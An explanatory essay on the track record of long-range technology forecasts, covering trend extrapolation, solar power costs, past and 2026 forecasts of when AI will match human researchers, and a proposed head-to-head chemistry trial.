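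The best-known list of forecasts is in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. It named 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel judge them. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight people with scientific backgrounds rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). About 45 of the 100 forecasts averaged 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts straight to people's homes and business use of computers, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

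Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list. They also gave a second list of 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is odds of five to one, or a probability of 83 per cent, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave everything on the main list a higher probability. He admits that the book is ambiguous about how far its lists were meant as predictions. If his reading is right, they expected more than 83 successes and got about 45.

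Every item on the main list predicted that something would happen, so every failed forecast was too optimistic. *the future is not what it used to be* (1998) discusses the same forecasts and finds that anyone who had projected the pace of change in materials, transport and medicines forward from 1966 would have expected far more progress than occurred. They would have expected too little only in electronics. But a panel that judges only the listed innovations cannot find pessimistic errors, because it does not consider the innovations that Kahn and Wiener left out.

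In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) scored 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents by NASA, the United Nations and others. A forecast could fail because the event came too early or too late. The margin on either side of the predicted date was 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that date, so a forecast made in 1990 about 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

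By that rule, 152 of the forecasts, or 35 per cent, succeeded. The success rate was slightly higher for forecasts about technology, at 37 per cent, and below 20 per cent for those about the economy. The results beat the uninformed guesses that Mullins used for comparison. Forecast events that did happen were as likely to come early as late, but this comparison understates the forecasters' optimism because it leaves out the events that never happened.

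Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48 per cent of the time, and those that relied on expert opinion 16 per cent. This is weaker evidence against experts than it seems, because all but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single document, the 1964 RAND study whose panel expected a moon base. The success rate of trend forecasts also varied a lot by document. NASA's *Outlook for Space* got 19 out of 28 right, while a United Nations report on agriculture got 2 out of 10.

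Mullins's company had earlier scored about 300 technology forecasts by the same 30 per cent rule (Fye and colleagues, 2013). According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of longer ones. Mullins found no such drop, with success rates of 34 per cent at ten years and 36 per cent beyond twenty.

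The rule allows a larger error for distant forecasts, with nine years either way for a forecast thirty years ahead but only three for one ten years ahead. This was true in both studies, so it can't explain why their results differ. The choice of documents might explain it, because the foundation that paid for the later study picked them partly for the rigour of their analysis.

Kott and Perconti's own results are much better than either. They took 81 predictions about ground warfare technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed yet anywhere in the world, even as a tested prototype. They scored each prediction on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

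The study came out two years before the forecasts' target date, so it may have scored a few too low if they came true in the remaining time. Some of the forecasts also contradicted each other. One source said that neither ground vehicles nor aircraft would have laser weapons by 2020, while two others expected an aircraft to carry a laser that could destroy other aircraft.

### Why the scores range from 14 to 76 per cent

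Much of the gap comes from how the forecasts are scored. Suppose that in 1995 somebody forecast a robotic scout vehicle by 2020, and it arrived in 2005. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks, because the vehicle existed by 2020. The forecast fails under the 30 per cent rule, which allows an error of only seven and a half years, because the vehicle arrived 15 years early.

Even with one set of forecasts and one panel, the score can depend on how success is measured. Kott and Perconti's average was 76 per cent, but 81 per cent of the statements were at least half true, and 89 per cent named something that researchers were still working on with some success. A research manager might reasonably want the last figure, since it shows whether money went in a sensible direction, though it also includes some weapons that nobody had yet managed to build.

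Vague wording makes forecasts even harder to score. Mullins's team had to score a 1964 forecast that soldiers would carry a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984. The bazooka had been in use since 1942, so either the forecasters had overlooked a famous weapon or they meant something else. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to assess. They also removed caveats, so a forecast that a weapon might be possible if research went well became a forecast that it would be available by 2020. This means a cautious forecast is scored as if it had been a confident one, whether it turns out right or wrong.

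A forecaster's score also depends on who marks the predictions and how strictly. Admirers of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil credit him with getting 86 per cent of his predictions right, but a much stricter reading of the same list gives about 7 per cent. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80 per cent of the predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) were at least partly right, but that is a lenient standard, because a long prediction has many parts and only one has to be right.

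A percentage also doesn't show how hard the forecasts were. Anyone could score 100 per cent by predicting only obvious things, such as that people will still use wheels in 2050. Kott and Perconti describe a small study that is easier to interpret. In 1981 researchers predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen within thirty years and that nine others would not, and they were right about 13 of the 18. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably had some predictive skill.

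Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that the few systematic studies, including Albright's, Fye's and Kott and Perconti's, share many of these weaknesses. Averaging their results into a single accuracy rate, such as 40 per cent, would be a mistake. Comparisons within a study are more trustworthy because the same people scored every forecast by the same rule.

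Two studies found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. In Albright's study, forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 per cent correct, while no other field reached 50 per cent. In Kott and Perconti's, forecasts about sensing, communication and other uses of information had an average accuracy score of 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. A machine that invents is largely an information technology, which might make its progress easier to predict, but the tests it depends on are often physical.

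Albright thinks the forecasters succeeded because they had an obvious trend to follow, since by 1967 computers and communication equipment had been getting better and cheaper for years.

### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how much error to expect in such forecasts. They used the logarithm of a technology's cost, which makes equal percentage changes the same size, so a fall from $100 to $50 counts the same as a fall from $2 to $1.

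In their model, the logarithm of a technology's price changes each year by a fixed amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. The drift is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. Shocks are permanent, so if a shortage of silicon raises the price of solar panels one year, the next year's change starts from the higher price.

The forecaster measures the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes and assumes that it will continue for τ years. If σ is the typical size of a shock, the error in the forecast has a variance of about

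σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The variance is the average squared error, and its square root is the typical error. The first term, τ, appears because each future year adds a new shock. The second term appears because the forecaster must estimate the drift from only m past changes. A slightly wrong drift adds the same error every year, so after τ years that error is τ times as large, and its square is τ² times as large.

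With five past changes, the two terms are equal five years ahead, but twenty years ahead the second is four times the first. A longer record therefore helps most with distant forecasts, though it can't remove the first term.

Solar panels make a good example. In 2013 they cost $0.82 for each watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, with an average drift of −0.10 and a typical shock of 0.15. A forecast for 2030 looks 17 years ahead:

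1. The logarithm should fall by 17 × 0.10 = 1.7. That multiplies the price by e<sup>−1.7</sup>, or about 0.18, so the central forecast is 15 cents.
2. The variance is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or about 0.58. Its square root is 0.76.
3. A 95 per cent range extends about 1.96 × 0.76 = 1.49 on either side. In terms of price, that means dividing or multiplying 15 cents by e<sup>1.49</sup>, or about 4.4.

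The range of 3 to 67 cents is wide, but it would still have been useful to someone deciding in 2013 whether to build a coal plant, because even the top of the range is below the 2013 price.

The simple formula underestimates forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond tested it by forecasting the prices of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, from various past dates. Each forecast used only the previous six years of prices and looked up to 20 years ahead. Across more than 6,000 forecasts, the errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

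The likely reason is that shocks are not independent, since one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model fitted well. Their corrected range for the cost of solar panels in 2030 runs from about 2 cents to $1.13, and they estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting because it excluded technologies that a forecaster at the time could not have known to exclude. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper over the whole period on record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Even among the rest, progress beyond about eleven years tended to be a little slower than the trend implied, although there was less data at that distance.

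Technologies that improve quickly are harder to forecast. The price of American milk fell by about 2 per cent a year, with shocks of about the same size. The cost of reading DNA fell by more than half in an average year, but a typical shock could more than double the cost or more than halve it again. If machine invention behaves like the technologies in the sample, someone who expects it to improve very fast should be less sure of the date.

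### Solar power and the experts

Experts on solar power mostly ignored the trend and were too pessimistic. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the large computer models that governments use to plan energy and climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year, and the highest was below 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by about 15 per cent a year.

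A system that cost $100 in 2010 would cost $77 in 2020 if its cost fell by 2.6 per cent a year, $54 at 6 per cent and $20 at 15 per cent. Nearly three thousand projections were all wrong in the same direction, which suggests that the modellers shared assumptions, so consulting more of them would not have helped.

In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues compared expert forecasts of energy costs with forecasts from simple statistical models based on past trends. The models came closer to actual 2019 costs, but both approaches underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues suspect that government support for clean energy had changed the pace of progress. By 2024, Chinese factories were selling solar panels for roughly ten cents a watt, already below the central forecast for 2030 given above, though well within its range.

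Experts on nuclear power made the opposite mistake. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that for several decades American forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three. So no simple correction, such as always expecting more progress than the experts do, would work for both technologies. Past costs gave reason to doubt both groups of experts, because solar power had been getting cheaper for decades and nuclear power had not.

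A trend in cost is a safer guide than a trend in use. Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth in solar power use, and found that solar could supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels supply 16 per cent of electricity by 2050. Solar power supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so the extrapolation will be far too high. The agency's figure looks much too low, since solar power's share of electricity nearly doubled in the three years to 2024.

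Farmer and Lafond warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from steady exponential growth, and they gave no margin of error for that forecast. Growth in use must eventually slow, if only because no energy source can supply more than 100 per cent of the world's energy. Cost can fall without any such obvious limit until it nears the price of the raw materials.

People can also see a trend that isn't there. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. In the United States it was rising by about 0.2 years a year, with no sign of speeding up. Farmer and Lafond's method would not have produced his forecast, because it assumes that the average past rate will continue.

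### Dating something that doesn't exist yet

Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, depended on inventions that nobody had yet made. Engineers needed new ways to print, etch and connect transistors, and Moore could not have said what those would be. He only had to assume that people would keep finding them. Popper's argument doesn't rule out this kind of forecast, because Moore predicted only the rate of progress, not the inventions themselves.

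Forecasters can extend a trend only once there is something to measure. Farmer and Lafond's earliest price for solar power is $256 a watt, from 1956, two years after Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell. A forecaster in 1940 had no solar price to extend, and the cost of coal, which has gone up and down for 150 years without a lasting trend, would not have helped predict when the solar cell would arrive.

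A trend in one component can sometimes help predict when a whole invention will become possible. Maxim thought that flight lacked only a light enough engine. Suppose an aeroplane needs an engine that weighs at most 7 kilograms per horsepower, the best engine today weighs 28 kilograms per horsepower, and that figure halves every ten years. The best engine will be light enough after two halvings, so somebody should be able to fly in about twenty years.

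This works only if the forecaster knows the threshold and the engine is the last missing part. In 1903 Langley had an engine of about 52 horsepower, while the Wrights had one of about 12. Langley's machine fell into the river and the Wrights' machine flew, partly because they had also worked out how to build a sound aircraft and control it. Someone who followed only the trend in engines would have expected Langley to succeed first.

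Trends can also help estimate when one technology will overtake another. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival that costs a third as much as solar power and, on average, stays at that price. If solar power's drift is −0.10 a year, it catches up in about 11 years, which is the natural logarithm of 3 (about 1.1) divided by 0.10.

The same calculation could give a date for machines to become cheaper inventors than people, but it would need a long record of what a working invention costs each of them to make. Nobody has kept such a record, and where machines have never produced a working invention, there is no machine cost to record. Forecasters have to use other trends, such as computing power or test scores, and then they face Maxim's problem of knowing what level is high enough for a machine to invent, and whether anything else is missing.

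## How have forecasts about inventive machines fared, and what do they say now?

People who forecast machine invention have mostly relied on judgement because they have no record of costs to extrapolate from. They have been making such forecasts since the 1950s, and many of the dates they predicted have passed.

### Ten years to a chess champion

On 14 November 1957 the economist Herbert Simon gave a speech, written with the computer scientist Allen Newell, at a banquet of operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like factory schedules. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) claimed that computers would soon go beyond "well-structured" problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known method. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy has no such method and is looking for words rather than numbers, and most inventing is similar.

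They had some evidence. Their own program could find proofs of theorems, another computer designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, and a third played a fair game of checkers. They admitted that such programs were still very few. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) reprints what they expected within ten years:

- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
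- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

The chess prediction was about thirty years too early, since no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until Deep Blue did in 1997. In Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, a chess expert recalls laughing at the prediction because he "knew too much about chess". The expert was right that it would not come true within ten years. Deep Blue never held the title, which was not at stake in that match, so a strained defense of Simon's prediction could rely on its exception about the rules.

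It is harder to say when the prediction about a theorem came true. In 1966, a year before the deadline, mathematicians using an interactive program called SAM proved a small result in algebra that answered an open question. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. That theorem was certainly important, but people had proposed it in 1852, and Appel and Haken designed the proof. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in logic from the 1930s, without human help during the search.

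Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would "discover and prove" the theorem. If discovering it includes thinking of the statement, McCune's program doesn't qualify either, because Robbins had supplied the statement. The result Claude reported in August 2026 about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function fits better, since nobody had given the model a target share of the zeros. So the prediction came true either on time or almost 59 years late, depending on how much help a computer may have and how important the theorem must be.

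### The last invention

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the early forecast closest to the conjecture about inventing machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) describes a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century, and he called it the last invention that people would need to make.

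He also gave other dates. Muehlhauser (2016), in a separate study of early forecasts about AI, tracked them down:

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | In 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", so 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | Machines that take over the hardest problems in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By the end of the century |
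| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good's best guess for when the machine would arrive moved from 1978 to 1994, so the expected wait grew from sixteen years to twenty-four.

Good's 1965 forecast failed, but he had claimed only better than even odds. Forecasts that deserve 60 per cent odds still fail four times in ten, so one miss is weak evidence against a forecaster. His other dates make his record worse, because even the latest, 2004, passed without such a machine.

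Some of the best-known forecasts from those years are less extreme in context. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person could do. Muehlhauser points out that Simon also expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as driving earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. The forecast was still wrong, since the machines of 1980 could do very little of what people did.

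Another famous forecast may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and the article contains enough mistakes to make his denial believable, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". But Minsky did write in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation".

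In the earliest survey that Muehlhauser found, from 1972, 67 computer scientists in or near the field estimated when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. About 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said between 20 and 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. The 50 years ended in 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Unless we count that year's language models as having adult human intelligence, the largest and most doubtful group was right. The period's famous quotations do not reflect how common such doubt was.

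### Go and the mathematics olympiad

After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, some people thought computers might need another hundred years to beat the best players at the board game Go. About nineteen years later, in March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

Sceptics who expected computers to take a long time to master Go usually cited the size of the game. Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) gives about 35<sup>80</sup> possible sequences of moves for chess and 250<sup>150</sup> for Go, or roughly 10<sup>124</sup> and 10<sup>360</sup>. But no computer could examine every sequence in chess either. AlphaGo learned which moves were worth examining by studying human experts' games and then playing against itself, so it could ignore nearly all the others. The sceptics had correctly calculated how long one method would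 take but had not allowed for a better one.

It is uncertain how wrong the experts were about Go. David Friedman wrote in Cato Unbound in 2018 that the earlier consensus had been at least five to ten more years. Hassabis (2026), who runs DeepMind, says the win came a decade before many experts had thought possible. A forum post, *June 2012*, describes an event at which reportedly none of 33 winners of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, foresaw a computer winning at Go within ten years. These are all recollections, and DeepMind's achievement looks more impressive if people expected a longer wait. Nobody seems to have surveyed the experts properly beforehand. The programmer of one leading Go program expected to need another decade, but other researchers told him at the time that he was too pessimistic.

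Forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, are much better documented because forecasters wrote down their probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to this result and to three others that also happened.

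| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

A common way to score a forecast of an event that happened is to subtract the forecast probability from 1 and square the result. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. On the olympiad, the experts scored 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, both far worse than if they had said 50 per cent.

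Rapid improvement in language models raised all four scores, so the forecasters made one large mistake rather than four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected too much of clean hydrogen and carbon capture in the same tournament.

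Across all 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

### A bet on the hardest problem

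A bet about the same olympiad shows how much a forecast can depend on its wording. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, gave at least 16 per cent. In a comment reproduced in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explains that they had confused two deadlines. He meant a system built before the July 2025 contest, while Yudkowsky had at one point said the end of 2025. Christiano's first estimate was below 4 per cent, and he raised it when he looked at actual problems and the marks needed for a medal.

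The two men had also discussed whether an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem. One reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought this more likely than a gold medal, because the problem that is hardest for people may be easy for a machine. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, but failed on the sixth, which was the hardest.

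Christiano had also used the definition from the IMO Grand Challenge, a project that set rules for such attempts. The rules required proofs in a formal language that a computer could check, written by a program that anybody could download before the contest. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, and neither company had released its model, so a strict judge could have ruled that no AI had won gold.

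### Always twenty years away

In 1993 Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed that colleagues who expected people to upload their minds to computers tended to expect it around the time they themselves would turn seventy. The magazine editor Kevin Kelly later generalized her observation, proposing that people predict a wonderful technology for the latest date at which they could still be alive to enjoy it. He called this the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

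A strict version of the law, in which forecasters predict that human-level AI will arrive just as they die, did badly when Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested it in *How We're Predicting AI*. They had 95 dated predictions, going back to 1950, and could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of them. Only 12 of the 55 predicted dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Dates spread evenly over the sixty years around each death would have fallen in that ten-year window about 17 per cent of the time.

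They found better support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, whether they were made in the 1960s or the 2000s. Such a date is close enough to interest research funders, but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before the prediction can be tested.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, this finding rests on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. They had mistaken a column recording how each person arrived at a date for one recording whether the person was an expert, so five people, including Good, appeared in both groups.

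Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's background. Among predictions by people who worked on general AI, 54 per cent gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent among those by other AI researchers. The other researchers were more cautious, with 23 per cent of their dates more than 75 years away. The groups are small, and the sample is not very representative. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of a similar collection came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

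### The dates on offer in 2026

None of the best-known current forecasts directly addresses whether machines will invent more cheaply than people, but several address closely related questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, and published the dates they predicted in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus, a public forecasting website, combines the answers of nearly two thousand people on each of its main AI questions. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. OpenAI and the Nobel Turing Challenge have set targets, which are not quite forecasts because people may set a target to motivate themselves without expecting to meet it.

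| Who and when | What is to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | AI does better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes four tests, including school mathematics and an old video game | August 2028 |
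| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI: one system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| Nobel Turing Challenge | AI systems that automate Nobel-quality discoveries | 2050 (target) |

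The typical panellist gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. If they do, the panel's date of 2050 is the year by which there is an even chance that they will have agreed. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, and it reaches 50 per cent some time later. This estimate is approximate because it combines the median answers to two separate questions.

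The Institute has also concluded from recent test results that its median expert substantially underestimates progress, as participants in its 2022 tournament did. This is a reason to expect high test scores sooner than the panel does. It is a weaker reason to move the 2050 date earlier, because a program can pass every chemistry test and still be useless in a laboratory.

OpenAI's target is harder to judge from outside. In September 2026 the company said, based on its own measurements, that it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had still needed a person to step in. If OpenAI announces an automated researcher in March 2028, the significance of the announcement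 will depend largely on how often a person had to help.

King considers the Nobel Turing Challenge ahead of schedule. He lists milestones such as laboratories that diagnose their own failed experiments and systems that can distinguish a wrong theory from a botched test, but he gives no dates for them, so it is hard to tell what schedule he is using. He also writes that no existing system matches the breadth and independence of a first-rate human scientist. Achieving that may be the hardest part of the challenge, and 24 years remain in which to do it.

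### What the doubters say

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has built intelligent machines for most of his life and thinks general AI is possible in principle. But Brooks (2017) argued that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and 1980s and were doing so again. He thought one of their mistakes was treating future AI as magic. If we don't know how a machine would work, we can't say what its limits are, and it is easy to assume it has none. Good's argument is open to this complaint because it depends on a machine that surpasses people at everything but includes no account of how to build one.

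Brooks also distinguished performance from competence. When a person does something well, we can usually guess what else that person can do. Someone who translates a chemistry paper into French can probably explain it. A machine may translate the paper superbly and fail to explain it, so a high score on one test is weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's. The agents that handled the engineering in the shadow evaluations and then chose hopeless research plans are an example.

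Some of Brooks's evidence is now out of date. In 2017 no program could understand a page of code as well as a student could after a month of lessons, and he cited this as evidence that computers were far from improving themselves. Language models now write and repair whole programs. He also criticized a forecast that robots would take 95 per cent of American grounds-maintenance jobs in 10 to 20 years, made when no robots were doing that work. That deadline falls between 2027 and 2037, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

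Yann LeCun, who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, objects to language models rather than to AI in general. The French magazine *Alliancy* reported in September 2026 that he considers them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a program needs to know how the physical world behaves in order to plan, and that it cannot learn this from text alone. If he is right, language models might become better inventors than people in software and mathematics while remaining poor at designing physical devices such as pumps.

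In the same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra amounts to general intelligence. He usually argues that language models do well on problems like those in their training data and fail unpredictably on others. This would be a serious handicap for an inventor, since inventions are new by definition. In 2026, models produced results in mathematics and chemistry that were not in anyone's data, which counts against the strongest form of his argument. The results are weaker evidence against the milder claim that such successes are unreliable, because the companies published few of their failures.

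Doubters can be overconfident too. Ryan Calo, a law professor, put AI with all the abilities of the human mind "somewhere between a century and infinity" away. Friedman replied in Cato Unbound that such AI was unlikely within ten or twenty years. He thought computers would probably become powerful enough in a few decades, but that nobody knew when someone would write the right program, so it could be next week or never.

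### Why the dates are so far apart

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from definitions. The AI Impacts survey asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet the median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The two groups were drawn from the same population, so the 69-year gap comes almost entirely from the wording. Perhaps people who read "task" think of summarising a report, and people who read "occupation" think of a particular surgeon or plumber.

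The definitions also leave out most of inventing. A system could meet Metaculus's definition by passing an exam and assembling a model car without ever having a new idea, while a program that designed excellent catalysts could fail a definition that requires playing video games.

Forecasters also disagree about which past cases to learn from. Someone who compares today's promises with Simon's and Good's will expect delays, while someone who compares them with forecasts since 2020 will expect things to happen sooner than predicted. Both comparisons are reasonable. The two simple rules that did so well in the 2022 tournament, assuming no change and extending the trend, can also disagree. They often lead to similar forecasts over three years but may lead to opposite ones over thirty.

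A related disagreement is whether the remaining work needs effort or insight. Armstrong and Sotala point out that people are fairly good at predicting how long hard work will take, as when engineers schedule a new chip, but not at predicting when someone will have a new idea. A forecaster who thinks larger versions of today's models will be enough can estimate a date by extending past trends. LeCun thinks something is missing, so he can't get a date from those trends.

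Bottlenecks such as clinical trials widen the gap between forecasts further. Suppose two forecasters agree that in 2030 a machine will propose drugs as well as the best chemists do. One counts a promising compound as success and answers 2030, while the other counts only a medicine that has passed trials, allows eight years for them, and answers 2038.

In most kinds of forecasting, people would slowly come to agree as they saw which predictions came true. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait a whole career to find out. Success on short-range questions doesn't settle whose long-range forecasts to trust either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people who did well on the early questions did not lean towards any particular view of the risks facing humanity by 2100.

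### A question that somebody could settle

The conjecture about inventing machines has no date, field or test. The following question has all three, and the figures in it are only an example:

> By 31 December 2030, will an AI system alone deliver at least 15 more new methods that work than professional chemists without AI, in a trial on 100 unpublished problems in synthetic chemistry? Each side would have 60 days and $20,000 for each problem.

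Each problem would name two ingredients and a product. The task would be to find a way to make the product from the ingredients in a single vessel, with a yield of at least 50 per cent. A panel of chemists with no ties to AI companies would choose problems with no published method. Both sides would use the same robotic laboratory at the same prices. The budget would have to cover salaries, computing, ingredients, robot time and every failed attempt.

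"Alone" would mean that people could restock and repair the machines but could not choose experiments or interpret results. The trial needs a system between levels 3 and 4 on King's scale of autonomy, which runs from 0 to 5. At level 3, a system runs its own experiments on a question that people have set, and at level 4 it also works out subsidiary questions for itself. The Molecule.one project of October 2026 would have broken the rule because chemists worked out why the first round had failed.

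Two outside laboratories would then repeat every method without knowing who had devised it. A method would count if both laboratories reached the required yield, and the panel would check that it was new.

A lead of 15 is required because luck alone would rarely produce one that large. Suppose each side has a 40 per cent chance of solving any given problem. On 100 problems, their totals would typically differ by about 7 either way, and the difference would reach 15 less than one time in twenty. On 20 problems, the typical difference would be about 3, so a result of nine against seven could easily be luck. The larger trial would cost $4 million in budgets alone.

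Nearly all of these choices could change the answer. In mathematics, where a program can check proofs, the machine might already win. In medicine, no trial that began today could finish by 2030. Moving the deadline to 2050 could change a no to a yes, but not a yes to a no, as long as somebody repeated the trial from time to time. Simon, for example, would have lost a bet on chess with a 1967 deadline but won it if the deadline had been 1997.

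The size of the budget could decide the winner. In METR's speedrun test, the best agent beat people only on budgets below about $3,300. If chemistry followed a similar pattern, the same machine might win with $2,000 a problem and lose with $20,000. The machine's owner would also want to leave out the cost of training it. If training cost $1 billion and the owner had to charge a thousandth of that to the trial, each problem would cost another $10,000, half of a $20,000 budget.

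If the machine competes against chemists without AI, the trial tests whether a machine alone beats people alone. But few chemists may work without AI by 2030, so the machine could win against people working under conditions no employer would choose. If the chemists can use AI, the machine has to beat people and AI working together, which is much harder. Adding a third group to the trial, so that the machine faces chemists both with and without AI, could settle both questions for another $2 million.

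Who picked the problems would also matter, because chemists might choose ones that suit their methods, and an AI company would choose ones that suit its model. If each side had to find its own problems, the trial would come closer to real inventing and to King's level 5, at which a system identifies important questions by itself. But the judges would then have to compare the value of different inventions, and they might disagree about value much more than about a yield.

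Finally, the organisers would have to say in advance what happens if nobody holds the trial. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that somebody will pay for the trial, and a 60 per cent chance that the machine wins if they do. The forecaster should answer 60 per cent if a missing trial cancels the question, but 24 per cent if it counts as a no.
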